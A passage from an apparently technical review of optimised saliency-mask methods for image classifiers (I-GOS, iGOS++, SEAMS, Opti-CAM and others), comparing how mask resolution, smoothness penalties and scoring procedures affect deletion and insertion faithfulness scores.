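The 2017 search followed the ordinary gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change to the mask. If a network is 99% certain of a bird, hiding slightly more of the head may change almost nothing, even though hiding the whole head would change a great deal. The search can then move slowly or stop at a poor mask. Qi and colleagues tried to avoid this with I-GOS, short for integrated-gradients optimised saliency, which uses the fact that the score is already known to be low when the mask is 0 everywhere. It works as follows:

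1. Start with a mask of 1 everywhere, so that the whole image is visible.
2. Scale the mask to 1/20 of its values, then 2/20, and so on up to 20/20. At each of these 20 points, add fresh random noise to the image and compute the gradient of the class score with respect to the mask. Average the 20 gradients.
3. Add the ordinary gradients of the size and TV penalties.
4. Try a large step downhill. Keep shrinking it until the objective falls by enough, or until the step reaches a set minimum.
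5. Clip the mask to values between 0 and 1 and repeat, usually 10 to 20 times.

Step 2 is the integrated gradient. With noise $n_s$ at the *s*-th of the 20 points, it is

$$d(M) = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{s=1}^{20} \nabla_M\, f_c\big(\Phi(I + n_s,\ \tfrac{s}{20}\,\mathrm{up}(M))\big)$$

where up(*M*) is the mask after enlargement to the size of the image. Step 4 is a line search. If *T* is the total gradient from steps 2 and 3 and *F* is the whole objective, the program accepts a step of length α when

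$$F(M - \alpha T) - F(M) \le -\alpha\beta \lVert T \rVert^2$$

Qi and colleagues set β to 0.0001, so the program can accept long steps even if they lower the objective only slightly. Longer steps can reduce the number of integrated gradients it has to compute, each of which requires 20 passes through the network.

Qi and colleagues conjecture that this direction is better, but they have no proof that the search converges. They prove that for a quadratic function with its minimum at the baseline, the integrated gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a constant, which is 0.525 when the integral is approximated with 20 points. Any benefit must therefore come from the more complicated shape of a real network's score.

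In their tests on a 28×28 grid with the same penalty weights, I-GOS reached a total objective of 0.61, against 0.68 for the 2017 method (lower is better). At two lighter settings of the weights, it reached 0.37 against 0.49 and 0.22 against 0.33. Both methods used the same grid and objective, so these results show that I-GOS searched better.

### Enlarging the mask inside the search

The function up(*M*) is what lets I-GOS work at any resolution. Before each test of a coarse mask, the program enlarges it to image size by bilinear interpolation. The objective becomes

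$$f_c(\Phi(I, \mathrm{up}(M))) + \lambda_1 \lVert 1 - M \rVert_1 + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(M)$$

Grad-CAM also enlarges by bilinear interpolation, but only after computing the heatmap, so it doesn't test whether the pixels in the interpolated areas matter. I-GOS enlarges every candidate mask before testing it on the network, soft edges included, and uses the result to adjust the coarse values.

The gradient for a coarse cell shows how this works. If $w_{ij}(p)$ is the share of cell (*i*, *j*) in the enlarged mask's value at pixel *p*, then

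$$\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial M_{ij}} = \sum_p w_{ij}(p)\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial\,\mathrm{up}(M)_p}$$

On a 7×7 grid over a 224×224 image, a cell away from the border affects an area about 64 pixels across, with the most weight at its centre. The cell's gradient sums the effects of all the pixels in that area on the score. Suppose a bird fills part of a cell and a branch fills the rest. If hiding the branch has no effect on the score, its pixels add nothing to this sum, but hiding them still increases the size penalty. The program lowers the cell's value only if the effect of hiding the bird outweighs the penalty for hiding both the bird and the branch.

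This also avoids Grad-CAM's receptive-field problem, because each mask cell acts directly on the pixels it covers. The mask's edges still can't follow a bird's outline more closely than the grid allows, but the program accounts for that error when choosing the values.

### How a mask can break a leg without marking it

*iGOS++* (Khorram, Lawson and Li, 2021) uses a photograph of a tiger beetle, which has long, thin legs, to show what can go wrong on a fine grid. At 224×224, I-GOS produced a scattered mask that broke the legs at a few points. When given only the 6% of pixels that this mask ranked highest, the network had very low confidence in "tiger beetle". Its confidence was 99.2% when given the same number of pixels from the iGOS++ mask, which covered whole legs.

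A scattered mask like this one is adversarial. Applying it does lower the score, so it is accurate in the narrow sense that the legs mattered and breaking them was enough to lower the score. But a person who reads it as a map of the evidence will wrongly conclude that the network used a few isolated dots.

The size penalty encourages this, and doing it on a finer grid reduces the penalty more. For example, a leg 3 pixels wide and 64 pixels long might lie along a single row of cells. On a pixel-level grid, a 3×3-pixel gap might be enough to break it.

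| Grid | Cells to break the leg | Cells to cover the leg | Saving from breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224×224 | 9 | 192 | 21 times |
| 28×28 | 1 | 8 | 8 times |
| 14×14 | 1 | 4 | 4 times |
| 7×7 | 1 | 2 | 2 times |

A single cell of the 7×7 grid covers half of the leg and probably part of the body, so a mask that breaks the leg there also marks much of the evidence. At 224×224, a mask can break the leg by marking 9 pixels out of 192. The coarse grid therefore reduces the incentive to break the leg but doesn't remove it.

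Fine grids also allow patterns unrelated to the object, such as the shapes in the sky that Fong and Vedaldi found. With 50,176 free values, an optimiser can produce speckles and sharp lines that disturb the network. On an enlarged 28×28 mask, neighbouring pixels in a row can differ by at most one eighth of the full range, which rules out most of these patterns.

The insertion score can reveal an adversarial mask because it measures whether the highest-ranked pixels are enough for recognition, and dots taken from six legs are not enough. The deletion score can't reveal one, since it improves with the same fall in confidence that the mask was optimised to cause.

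### The I-GOS ablation

Qi and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time and measured the effect on VGG19, a 19-layer network, at two grid sizes. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better.

| Version of I-GOS | 224×224 insertion | 28×28 insertion | 224×224 deletion | 28×28 deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.5246 | 0.5701 | 0.0336 | 0.0899 |
| No TV penalty | 0.3712 | 0.5181 | 0.0308 | 0.0841 |
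| No added noise | 0.4194 | 0.5634 | 0.0559 | 0.0872 |
| Fixed step size | 0.5024 | 0.5403 | 0.0393 | 0.0906 |

Removing the TV penalty reduced the insertion score by 29% at 224×224 and by 9% at 28×28, and slightly improved the deletion score at both sizes. Adversarial masks should produce this combination, because they are better at disrupting the classification but worse at showing which parts of the image the network relies on.

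Removing the noise cut the insertion score by 20% at 224×224 but by only 1% at 28×28. In an example with a daddy longlegs, the mask covered the whole legs when the program added noise. Without noise, the mask scored worse on insertion, and Qi and colleagues suggest this may be because it only broke up each leg instead of covering it. But the deletion score at 224×224 also got worse without noise, which adversarial masks alone would not explain. The noise may also have helped the search avoid poor stopping points.

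These results are strong evidence that fine masks need more protection, because the network and the basic method stayed the same while the grid size changed. The size of the effect is less certain, because Qi and colleagues held the penalty weights constant within each resolution but not necessarily across resolutions. Removing the TV penalty may therefore have been a bigger change at one grid size than at the other.

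When the network's confidence was below 0.01 or its prediction was wrong, even the complete I-GOS method often found masks whose pixels didn't restore the prediction until almost the whole image had been reinserted.

### Separate masks for removing and keeping evidence

Khorram and colleagues, some of whom also worked on I-GOS, responded by adding the insertion test to the objective in iGOS++. Removing the highlighted pixels must lower the score, and showing them alone must support the original prediction. Removing a few dots on a leg can lower the score, but those dots alone should not be enough to support the prediction.

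Simply adding an insertion term for the same mask gave poor results, so Khorram and colleagues used a deletion mask $M_x$ and an insertion mask $M_y$, and multiplied them to get the final mask $M_{xy}$. Leaving the image and baseline out of the notation, the program minimises

$$f_c(\Phi(M_x)) - f_c(\Phi(1 - M_y)) + f_c(\Phi(M_{xy})) - f_c(\Phi(1 - M_{xy})) + g(M_{xy})$$

where *g* contains the size and smoothness penalties. The expression 1 − *M* reverses a mask, so that only the highlighted pixels remain visible. The first two terms give each mask its own task, and the next two require the product to do both. Since 0 means "remove", a 0 in either mask gives a 0 in the product. The final map therefore includes pixels highlighted by either mask, and the size penalty keeps the total small.

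On ResNet50 at 224×224, the deletion mask alone had a deletion score of 0.0268 and an insertion score of 0.5008. The insertion mask scored 0.0594 and 0.7184, and was smoother and less scattered. The product of the two masks scored 0.0328 and 0.7261, nearly as good as the deletion mask on deletion and slightly better than the insertion mask on insertion.

The new smoothness term, bilateral total variation, takes the colours of the image into account:

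$$\mathrm{BTV}(M) = \sum_u e^{-\nabla I(u)^2/\sigma^2}\,\lVert \nabla M(u) \rVert_\beta^\beta$$

Here ∇*I* is the difference in the image between neighbouring pixels and ∇*M* is the difference in the mask. If two neighbours have the same colour, the exponential is 1 and any change in the mask between them receives the full penalty. With σ = 0.01, as in the experiments, a colour difference of 0.01 reduces the penalty to 37% and one of 0.02 reduces it to 2%. A break in the mask in the middle of a uniformly dark leg is therefore heavily penalised, but the mask can change with almost no penalty where the leg meets a pale background.

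This term can mislead anyone reading the map, because it makes the edges of the mask follow the edges in the photograph whether or not the network used them. To check that the image alone doesn't determine their maps, Khorram and colleagues trained a small network on pictures of clothing, once with the correct labels and once with random ones, and got clearly different masks. But that test doesn't show whether the exact position of an outline comes from the network or from the colours in the image.

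The ablation on ResNet50 again covered two grid sizes. "Simple sum" means one mask with both a deletion and an insertion term.

| Version | 224×224 insertion | 28×28 insertion | 224×224 deletion | 28×28 deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GOS | 0.5846 | 0.5986 | 0.0420 | 0.1059 |
| Insertion term only | 0.6192 | 0.7231 | 0.0760 | 0.1321 |
| Simple sum | 0.6175 | 0.5103 | 0.0322 | 0.2037 |
| iGOS++, no noise | 0.5943 | 0.7108 | 0.0490 | 0.0904 |
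| iGOS++, fixed step size | 0.5695 | 0.7060 | 0.0332 | 0.1052 |
| iGOS++, no BTV | 0.6742 | 0.6825 | 0.0245 | 0.0813 |
| iGOS++, complete | 0.7261 | 0.7284 | 0.0328 | 0.0929 |

Removing the BTV term again improved deletion and worsened insertion at both sizes, with insertion falling by roughly 0.05 at each. The noise and the line search mattered much more at 224×224, where removing them lowered insertion by 0.13 and 0.16 respectively, compared with about 0.02 each at 28×28. So a fine mask can be poor because the optimisation didn't reach a better one, as well as because the objective gives good scores to the wrong masks.

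The simple sum did worst at 28×28. But at 224×224 it matched the insertion-only version on insertion and did much better on deletion, so the argument for using two masks depends on the complete method's higher insertion score at that resolution.

*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that iGOS++ improves insertion scores over earlier methods by 10% on a 7×7 grid and by more than 21% on the 28×28 and 224×224 grids. The larger gain on fine grids fits the idea that iGOS++ suppresses adversarial masks. But the method now optimises almost the same quantity that the insertion score measures, so the score is no longer an independent check. Khorram and colleagues also multiplied the size penalty's weight by ten at 224×224 to keep the masks from spreading, so differences between grids don't reflect resolution alone.

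Masks optimised on a coarser grid can also be adversarial. iGOS++ produced one at 28×28 for an image that the network had classified wrongly and with little confidence. Before relying on a particular map, a user should therefore check the insertion curve for that image, ideally with a different baseline from the one used to optimise the mask.

### Masks for vision-language models

*Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (Xing, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) adapts iGOS++ to vision-language models. These models often resize and crop an image in several ways, or pass it through several vision networks, so there may be no single feature map to enlarge. Xing and colleagues apply one mask to the image before these steps. The mask is then cropped along with the image, and its values still refer to places in the original picture.

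A written answer has no single class score, and much of it may not depend on the image. In "the painting was created by Leonardo da Vinci", a model can predict "was" and "by" from the grammar. Xing and colleagues compare the probability of each token, a word or piece of a word, with the original image and with a fully blurred one:

$$\mathrm{LLR}_t = \log P(a_t \mid \text{image}) - \log P(a_t \mid \text{blurred image})$$

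The method holds the question and the earlier tokens of the answer constant, so a large difference in a token's probability shows that the token depends on the image. The program optimises the sum of these tokens' log probabilities. It always leaves out the first token, because that token's probability also depends heavily on how the sentence will begin.

The example settings in the released code use a 32×32 mask. Xing and colleagues don't explain the choice, but the mask has 1,024 free values, close to the 784 of the 2017 method, and should offer similar protection against fine disruptive patterns. They also keep the bilateral smoothness term and the blurred baseline. On MMVP, a set of questions about visual details, LLaVA-1.5 had an insertion score of 0.811 with the blurred baseline, compared with 0.696 with random noise and 0.644 with a blank image. Changing the baseline affects the test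 as well as the search, so some of that difference may come from the scoring.

Xing and colleagues went back to a single mask for deletion and insertion, mainly to save time. Two masks scored 0.008 to 0.012 higher on insertion across three sets of questions. This gap is surprisingly small, given that the simple sum failed at 28×28 in the iGOS++ study. Xing and colleagues had added an extra size penalty that fades as the search proceeds, to make the early steps more stable, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two studies. Removing it lowered insertion from 0.811 to 0.794 on MMVP and had no effect on the other two sets. The difference may come from the models or from how the scores were computed.

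The method works only if the model's answer depends on the image. Otherwise, no choice of grid can produce a meaningful map. Xing and colleagues kept only 34% to 47% of the questions from the three sets, because in the others at least one model's answer didn't change clearly when they blurred the image.

### Full-resolution masks without a smoothness penalty

SEAMS, the most recent method in this line, goes back to one mask value per pixel. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), who present it in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, argue that an explanation should be precise enough to separate parts of an object from the background. SEAMS uses a 224×224 mask for most networks and a 518×518 mask (268,324 values) for a version of the vision transformer DINOv2 whose native input is that size.

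SEAMS plays the opposite game from I-GOS. It looks for a small set of pixels that keeps the network's output the same when the program replaces everything else. The objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert g(\mathcal{A}(\tilde{x})) - g(x) \rVert^2\right] + \lambda_\alpha\,\alpha$$

where *g* is the output to preserve, *x* is the original image and $\tilde{x}$ is the masked one. The symbol 𝒜 stands for random changes to the masked image, and α is a budget for how much of the image the mask may keep. In SEAMS, a mask value of 1 marks a pixel as evidence.

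There is no TV penalty, and the random changes are the main protection against masks that depend on exact pixel patterns. At every step the program may crop, enlarge, flip, blur or recolour the masked image and rotate it by up to 25 degrees, and the output must still match the output for the original image. These changes are far larger than Fong and Vedaldi's shift of up to three pixels, which had the same purpose.

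The budget α keeps the mask small. The program gives each pixel a positive number, divides it by the average over all pixels, multiplies by α and caps the result at 1. With four pixels and a budget of 0.25, each pixel gets a mask value of 0.25 if all the numbers are 1. If one number rises to 9, the average becomes 3, that pixel's mask value rises to 0.75 and the others fall to about 0.08. Raising one pixel's number therefore lowers the mask values of the others, and the finished masks are almost entirely 0s and 1s.

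SEAMS replaces the removed pixels with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same image. The distorted copy changes at every step, which discourages the program from relying on colours and textures that survive blurring. But its share of the mixture equals the budget α. On a small vision transformer, the masks for class probability ended with an average budget of 0.017 on ten images, so the blurred copy then made up about 98% of the replacement.

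When Trędowicz and colleagues kept the blurred picture around the highlighted pixels, the average class probability on the ten images was 0.93. When they replaced the blur with plain grey, the average was 0.68, and the probability for a photograph of a coucal, a kind of bird, dropped from 1.00 to 0.26. They acknowledge that the highlighted pixels were enough only in combination with the blurred surroundings.

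SEAMS did much better than iGOS++ at finding pixels sufficient to preserve the prediction. With the top 10% of pixels kept and the rest filled in from their neighbours, a larger vision transformer gave the correct class an average probability of 74.2% for SEAMS, compared with 42.8% for iGOS++. But when Trędowicz and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels first, iGOS++ did better, with an area under the curve of 27.4 against 39.7, where lower is better. Much of this is due to the methods' objectives. In a basket of strawberries, one strawberry may be enough to preserve the prediction, so SEAMS can leave out the rest, and removing that one leaves plenty of evidence for the class. The comparison provides little evidence about resolution because the methods differ in many other ways.

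Trędowicz and colleagues ran SEAMS five times on the same images and network with different random seeds. For class probability on the small vision transformer, the correlation between masks was 0.84, but only about 62% of the pixels highlighted in either of two masks were highlighted in both. The general area is therefore fairly stable, but many of the individual pixels depend on the seed.

They also scored masks on a network that wasn't used to make them. Masks made with the small vision transformer kept 53.6% of the class probability on a convolutional network, compared with 58.8% on the transformer itself. This is evidence that the masks don't work only because of one network's quirks. However, a random scatter of 10% of the pixels kept 43.9% in the same test, because evenly scattered pixels let the filling-in procedure reconstruct much of the image. The advantage of SEAMS over this control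 therefore looks real but modest.

### An optimised map can still be coarse

Optimisation and fine detail don't have to go together. Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Opti-CAM*, keep the feature maps that Grad-CAM uses but choose their weights by a search for each image. The map is

$$S(u) = \sum_k \mathrm{softmax}(u)_k\,A^k$$

where $A^k$ is the *k*-th feature map, and softmax turns the numbers in *u* into positive weights that add up to 1. The program enlarges this map to image size, rescales it, multiplies the image by it and runs the network. It then adjusts *u* to raise the score for the chosen class.

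As in I-GOS, the search includes the enlargement step. But the program can only mix existing feature maps, so at the last convolutional layer it produces a 14×14 map on VGG-16 and a 7×7 map on ResNet50, however long it runs. Maps this coarse leave little room for speckles or thin cuts, but they also make it hard to trace a leg.

Opti-CAM did very well on the task it optimised and less well on others. On ResNet50, masking the image with its map lowered the network's confidence by an average of 1.5%, compared with 12.2% for Grad-CAM. It did worse than Grad-CAM on insertion (0.620 against 0.663, where higher is better) and deletion (0.197 against 0.147, where lower is better). Zhang and colleagues argue that these two scores favour small, compact maps.

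The low average drop is also weak evidence of a good explanation. Fake-CAM, a deliberately useless map that highlights almost the whole image, had an average drop of 0.8%. But Opti-CAM raised the network's confidence above its original level on 92.8% of images, compared with 46.0% for Fake-CAM, so it did more than leave the image unchanged. Since Grad-CAM and Opti-CAM use the same kind of coarse grid, the differences between them come from how they choose the weights, not from higher resolution.

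## How does resolution change the scores that measure faithfulness?

When the same method runs on a finer grid, its deletion score usually improves and its insertion score usually gets worse. The change comes partly from the maps themselves and partly from the scoring, because some researchers remove the image in blocks and others pixel by pixel.

### Scores from 7×7 to 224×224

The figures below are from Qi and colleagues (2020) and Khorram and colleagues (2021), who averaged scores over 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Each entry gives the deletion score (lower is better) and then the insertion score (higher is better) for a ResNet50. The "2017 mask" is Fong and Vedaldi's method.

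| Method | 7×7 | 28×28 | 224×224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 mask | 0.2259 / 0.6003 | 0.1151 / 0.5559 | 0.0468 / 0.4962 |
| I-GOS | 0.1607 / 0.6632 | 0.1059 / 0.5986 | 0.0420 / 0.5846 |
| iGOS++ | 0.1810 / 0.7332 | 0.0929 / 0.7284 | 0.0328 / 0.7261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1675 / 0.6521 | – | – |
| RISE | – | – | 0.1196 / 0.5637 |
| Integrated gradients | – | – | 0.0907 / 0.2921 |

I-GOS's deletion score fell by 74% and its insertion score by 12% from the coarsest grid to the finest. For iGOS++, the scores fell by 82% and 1%, respectively.

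Grad-CAM doesn't optimise either score, yet at 7×7 it came within 4% of I-GOS on deletion and 2% on insertion. Compared with the 7×7 Grad-CAM map, the 224×224 I-GOS mask is four times better on deletion and 10% worse on insertion. Nearly all of that difference appears only when I-GOS uses a finer grid.

The comparison on VGG19 starts at 14×14, the size of Grad-CAM's map on that network. Excitation backprop is an older method that passes the class score back through the network's layers.

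| Method | 14×14 | 28×28 | 112×112 | 224×224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 mask | 0.1753 / 0.5647 | 0.1056 / 0.5335 | 0.0728 / 0.4377 | 0.0482 / 0.4158 |
| I-GOS | 0.1213 / 0.6387 | 0.0899 / 0.5701 | 0.0609 / 0.5153 | 0.0336 / 0.5246 |
| iGOS++ | 0.1123 / 0.7061 | 0.0796 / 0.7066 | – | 0.0344 / 0.6537 |
| Excitation backprop | 0.2328 / 0.5452 | 0.2202 / 0.5256 | 0.2053 / 0.4966 | 0.2037 / 0.4728 |
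| Grad-CAM | 0.1527 / 0.5938 | – | – | – |

Deletion scores improved at every step here too, but insertion scores changed less regularly. The insertion score for I-GOS was worst at 112×112 and recovered slightly at 224×224. For iGOS++, it stayed level up to 28×28 and then fell by 7%.

Very small differences in these tables mean little. Khorram and colleagues report an insertion score for iGOS++ at 28×28 on ResNet50 of 0.7332 in a supplementary table but 0.7284 in their main table. The main table also lists 0.7332 for 7×7, so it isn't clear that the insertion score fell between 7×7 and 28×28.

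### Why finer maps do better on deletion and coarser maps on insertion

Both teams attribute the insertion pattern to context. A 32×32 block covers 2% of the image and can show a bird's whole head. A network can't recognise much from the same number of pixels scattered evenly, one in every 7×7 patch. Scattered pixels do better on deletion, as they did with the tiger beetle's legs.

On ResNet50, iGOS++ loses little insertion score at 224×224. Its insertion and smoothness terms help even its fine masks restore whole parts of an object. This suggests that a fine grid does not always lead to isolated pixels, and that insertion depends more on whether the highlighted pixels are connected than on grid size.

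The VGG19 results support this only partly. From 14×14 to 224×224, the insertion score fell by 0.114 with I-GOS and by 0.052 with iGOS++, so iGOS++ still had about half of the loss. Khorram and colleagues used the same settings for every network, and settings chosen for VGG19 might reduce the remaining loss.

Excitation backprop helps to separate the two effects because it doesn't search for a mask. Its insertion score fell by 13% from 14×14 to 224×224, close to the 18% fall for I-GOS, but its deletion score improved by only 12%, compared with 72% for I-GOS. Insertion scores can therefore fall without mask optimisation, while the very large gains on deletion appear in the masks optimised for deletion.

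*POLY-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022) later scored maps of every size in the same way, enlarging each to 224×224 and then removing or restoring 224 image pixels at a time. It compared maps from single layers of a ResNet50 with maps that combine the last layer's map with sharper ones from earlier layers. The table shows deletion scores and then insertion scores for one of the paper's three weightings.

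| Finest grid used | Single layer | Combined layers |
|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 0.31 / 0.65 | 0.31 / 0.65 |
| 14×14 | 0.26 / 0.65 | 0.31 / 0.65 |
| 28×28 | 0.24 / 0.61 | 0.29 / 0.66 |
| 56×56 | 0.27 / 0.54 | 0.28 / 0.67 |
| 112×112 | 0.33 / 0.55 | 0.28 / 0.67 |

As resolution rises to 28×28, the single-layer maps score better on deletion and worse on insertion, as usual. Beyond that, deletion gets worse too, because early layers carry little information about the class. The combined maps improve slightly on both scores. A finer map can therefore improve deletion without worsening insertion, as long as the added detail falls on the evidence for the class.

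Some of the advantage that pixel-level maps have on deletion may also reflect what the network uses. *Smooth Deep Saliency*, a 2024 paper on reducing the noise that downsampling layers leave in saliency maps, suggests that these layers make some pixels count more than others. If so, a pixel-level map can rank those pixels first, which a 7×7 map is too coarse to do. One of the paper's smoothing methods raised the insertion score by 0.84% but made the deletion score 16.2% worse.

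### Scoring by cell and by pixel

Qi and colleagues scored each map on its own grid, before enlarging it. Removing one cell of a 7×7 map deletes 1,024 image pixels, compared with one pixel for a 224×224 map. Khorram and colleagues reprint Qi and colleagues' scores for the older methods, so they probably scored their own maps the same way.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Take an image that is a single row of 12 pixels, with a map of three cells, each four pixels wide. The cells have the values 0.2, 1 and 0.8. Bilinear enlargement gives these pixel values:

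| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.975 | 0.925 | 0.875 | 0.825 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Suppose the model recognises a bird only by its eye, which occupies one pixel. The class probability is 0.9 when the eye is visible and 0 when it isn't. If the eye is in pixel 5, scoring by cell removes it in the first step, along with the rest of the middle cell. Scoring by pixel removes it in the eighth step, because interpolation has lowered pixel 5's value below that of every pixel in the right-hand cell.

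| Position of the eye | Deletion by cell | Deletion by pixel | Insertion by cell | Insertion by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 5 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| Pixel 9 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.64 |

The map and the model are the same in every column. Scoring by cell gives the map a much better score when the eye is in pixel 5 and a worse one when it is in pixel 9, so neither procedure always gives coarse maps better scores.

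Nearest-neighbour enlargement keeps the order of the cells but creates ties. All 1,024 pixels in each block of a 7×7 map enlarged this way have the same value, so the software has to order them by an arbitrary rule, such as their position in the array. Ties also occur where Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero or an optimised mask reaches its upper or lower limit.

The order given to tied regions can change the scores. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, present WaFR, a method that hides parts of an image and examines the influential parts more closely. On 224×224 images it fits a regression that leaves many patches tied, often at zero, so they add a weak second estimate to order them. Without this second estimate, insertion fell by 0.028 on ResNet50 and 0.044 on VGG16, while deletion improved by 0.003 on both. The drop in insertion on ResNet50 is larger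 than the full range of scores in the table of combined layers, 0.65 to 0.67.

On images of this size, the step size matters less than the order of deletion. If the probability falls steadily, measuring it after every 2% of the image instead of continuously changes the area under the curve by less than 0.01. I-GOS's deletion score differs by 0.12 between 7×7 and 224×224 masks, so coarse steps alone can't explain the difference.

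On very large images, an evenly spaced test can remove all the evidence in its first step and give very different maps almost the same score. A one per cent step on an 8,192×8,192 image removes about 670,000 pixels, ten times the area of a 256×256 target. Danese and colleagues therefore use logarithmic spacing, with very small steps at the start.

Some researchers report results at a few fixed percentages of pixels instead of the area under the curve. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested maps for a vision-language model after removing or restoring 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels. On one set of captioned photographs, a different method had the best insertion result at each of the three percentages. An area under the curve would have merged these results into a single ranking.

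### What replaces the removed pixels

The effect of replacing pixels depends on the map's resolution. Painting 1,024 isolated pixels grey creates 4,096 pixel-long edges between grey and image, while painting a 32×32 block, which has the same area, creates only 128. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) attributes the fall in class score during such tests to both the lost information and the unnatural look of an image with isolated pixels missing. Both effects improve the faithfulness score of a map whose highest values are scattered.

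Large pieces also cause problems. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that a ResNet's predictions changed quickly even when the pieces to be blacked out were chosen at random. Missing 16×16 patches affected vision transformers less than the ResNet. Random irregular pieces affected the transformers more than the patches did, probably because those pieces were larger on average.

Blurring avoids hard edges, although *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) notes that blurred images also differ from the images a model normally receives. Englebert and colleagues used a milder blur than Qi and colleagues, and both teams tested the following methods on ResNet50:

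| Method | Deletion, strong blur | Deletion, mild blur | Insertion, strong blur | Insertion, mild blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.168 | 0.31 | 0.652 | 0.65 |
| RISE | 0.120 | 0.28 | 0.564 | 0.67 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.091 | 0.16 | 0.292 | 0.52 |

Mild blur leaves recognisable content in the baseline image, so the probability falls later during deletion and rises sooner during insertion. The insertion scores of RISE and integrated gradients increased as expected, but Grad-CAM's did not, and RISE overtook it.

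The likely reason is that the scoring unit changed along with the blur. With the strong blur, Qi and colleagues scored Grad-CAM by 32×32 block and the other two methods by pixel. Englebert and colleagues scored all three by pixel, so Grad-CAM may have lost the benefit of restoring whole blocks. The two studies also used different images, and neither separates the effect of the blur from that of the scoring unit.

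*FRInGe* (2026) reduces the effect of leftover content by rescaling the probability *c* at each step:

$$\tilde{c} = \frac{c - p_{\text{blur}}}{p_{\text{orig}} - p_{\text{blur}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{orig}}$ and $p_{\text{blur}}$ are the probabilities for the original and the fully blurred image, and the result is limited to between 0 and 1. If they are 0.9 and 0.3, a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.5. The blur window grows with the image, so a larger copy of the same photograph loses a similar amount of detail. Rescaling the probabilities makes different blurs easier to compare, but it doesn't change the order in which the pixels disappear.

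Insertion scores from images of different sizes are not comparable. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports insertion scores for RISE of 0.978 on small pictures of handwritten digits, 0.61 on small colour photographs and 0.50 on ImageNet. The survey attributes the decline to the larger number of pixels needed to restore accuracy, but the tasks and networks also differed.

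### Comparing methods that use different grids

A fair comparison uses the same removal unit, replacement and steps for every map. Averaging a 224×224 mask into a 7×7 grid and scoring it by cell tests whether the mask highlights the right area. Enlarging a 7×7 map and scoring it by pixel tests whether its finer ordering is useful. If a fine map scores better only on the pixel-level test, it adds detail, or at least something the network responds to, but doesn't identify the general location any better.

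The comparison should also include both insertion and deletion scores. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) treats insertion as the main score, because adversarial effects can distort deletion. But Qi and colleagues warn that insertion alone doesn't expose blurry masks that include irrelevant areas.

These precautions matter more when a method optimises the scores it will be judged by. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains a network called AHA to produce pixel-level maps by optimising approximations of the deletion and insertion scores. To avoid adversarial patterns, AHA ranks regions instead of single pixels during training. The regions come from grids that shift at random and vary in size from 7×7 to 28×28.

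They compared AHA with vision-transformer methods that give one value per patch. The best of these, TIS, measures how the output changes when it removes groups of patches. ViT-B/16 divides the image into a 14×14 grid of patches, and ViT-B/32 into a 7×7 grid. Each entry again gives the deletion score and then the insertion score.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.1420 / 0.6381 | 0.1702 / 0.6094 |
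| AHA | 0.1381 / 0.6112 | 0.1471 / 0.5649 |
| AHA, three extra steps per image | 0.1215 / 0.6485 | 0.1261 / 0.6080 |

Without the extra steps, the pixel-level method scored better on deletion and the patch-level method scored better on insertion, as in the older results. Both gaps were wider on the network with larger patches. This is consistent with an effect of resolution, although AHA and TIS differ in much more than their grids.

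The extra steps adjust AHA for each image using the same objective, so better scores are to be expected. Schinagl and colleagues partly guard against this by averaging over black, grey and blurred replacements. They also report gains on ROAD and on a comparison with object outlines, which AHA doesn't train on, so these gains are better evidence than another improvement on deletion.

A random map is a useful control. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes deletion, insertion and similar measures as so sensitive to arbitrary choices that their rankings of methods can't be trusted. But it also cites work on ordinary object classification in which several methods beat a random baseline after correction for multiple comparisons. So the scores can show that a map is better than chance even when they can't show which of two good maps is better.

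### Average Drop, ADCC, ROAD and ARCC

Researchers also use measures that don't follow the deletion and insertion procedure. Domeniconi and colleagues, at the University of Bologna, examined several of them in 2026. For a map *M* scaled to values between 0 and 1, Average Drop is the share of the class probability *f* that the model loses when a program multiplies the image *X* by the map:

$$\mathrm{AD} = \frac{\max\left(0,\ f(X) - f(X \odot M)\right)}{f(X)}$$

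Lower is better, and a map of all 1s gets a perfect score, just as Fake-CAM got a nearly perfect one. ADCC tries to prevent this by adding two more measures. Complexity is the average value of the map. Coherency is the correlation between the map and a second map, which the same method makes from the masked image. ADCC is their harmonic mean, with the terms arranged so that higher is better:

$$\mathrm{ADCC} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\mathrm{Coherency}} + \dfrac{1}{1 - \mathrm{Complexity}} + \dfrac{1}{1 - \mathrm{AD}}}$$

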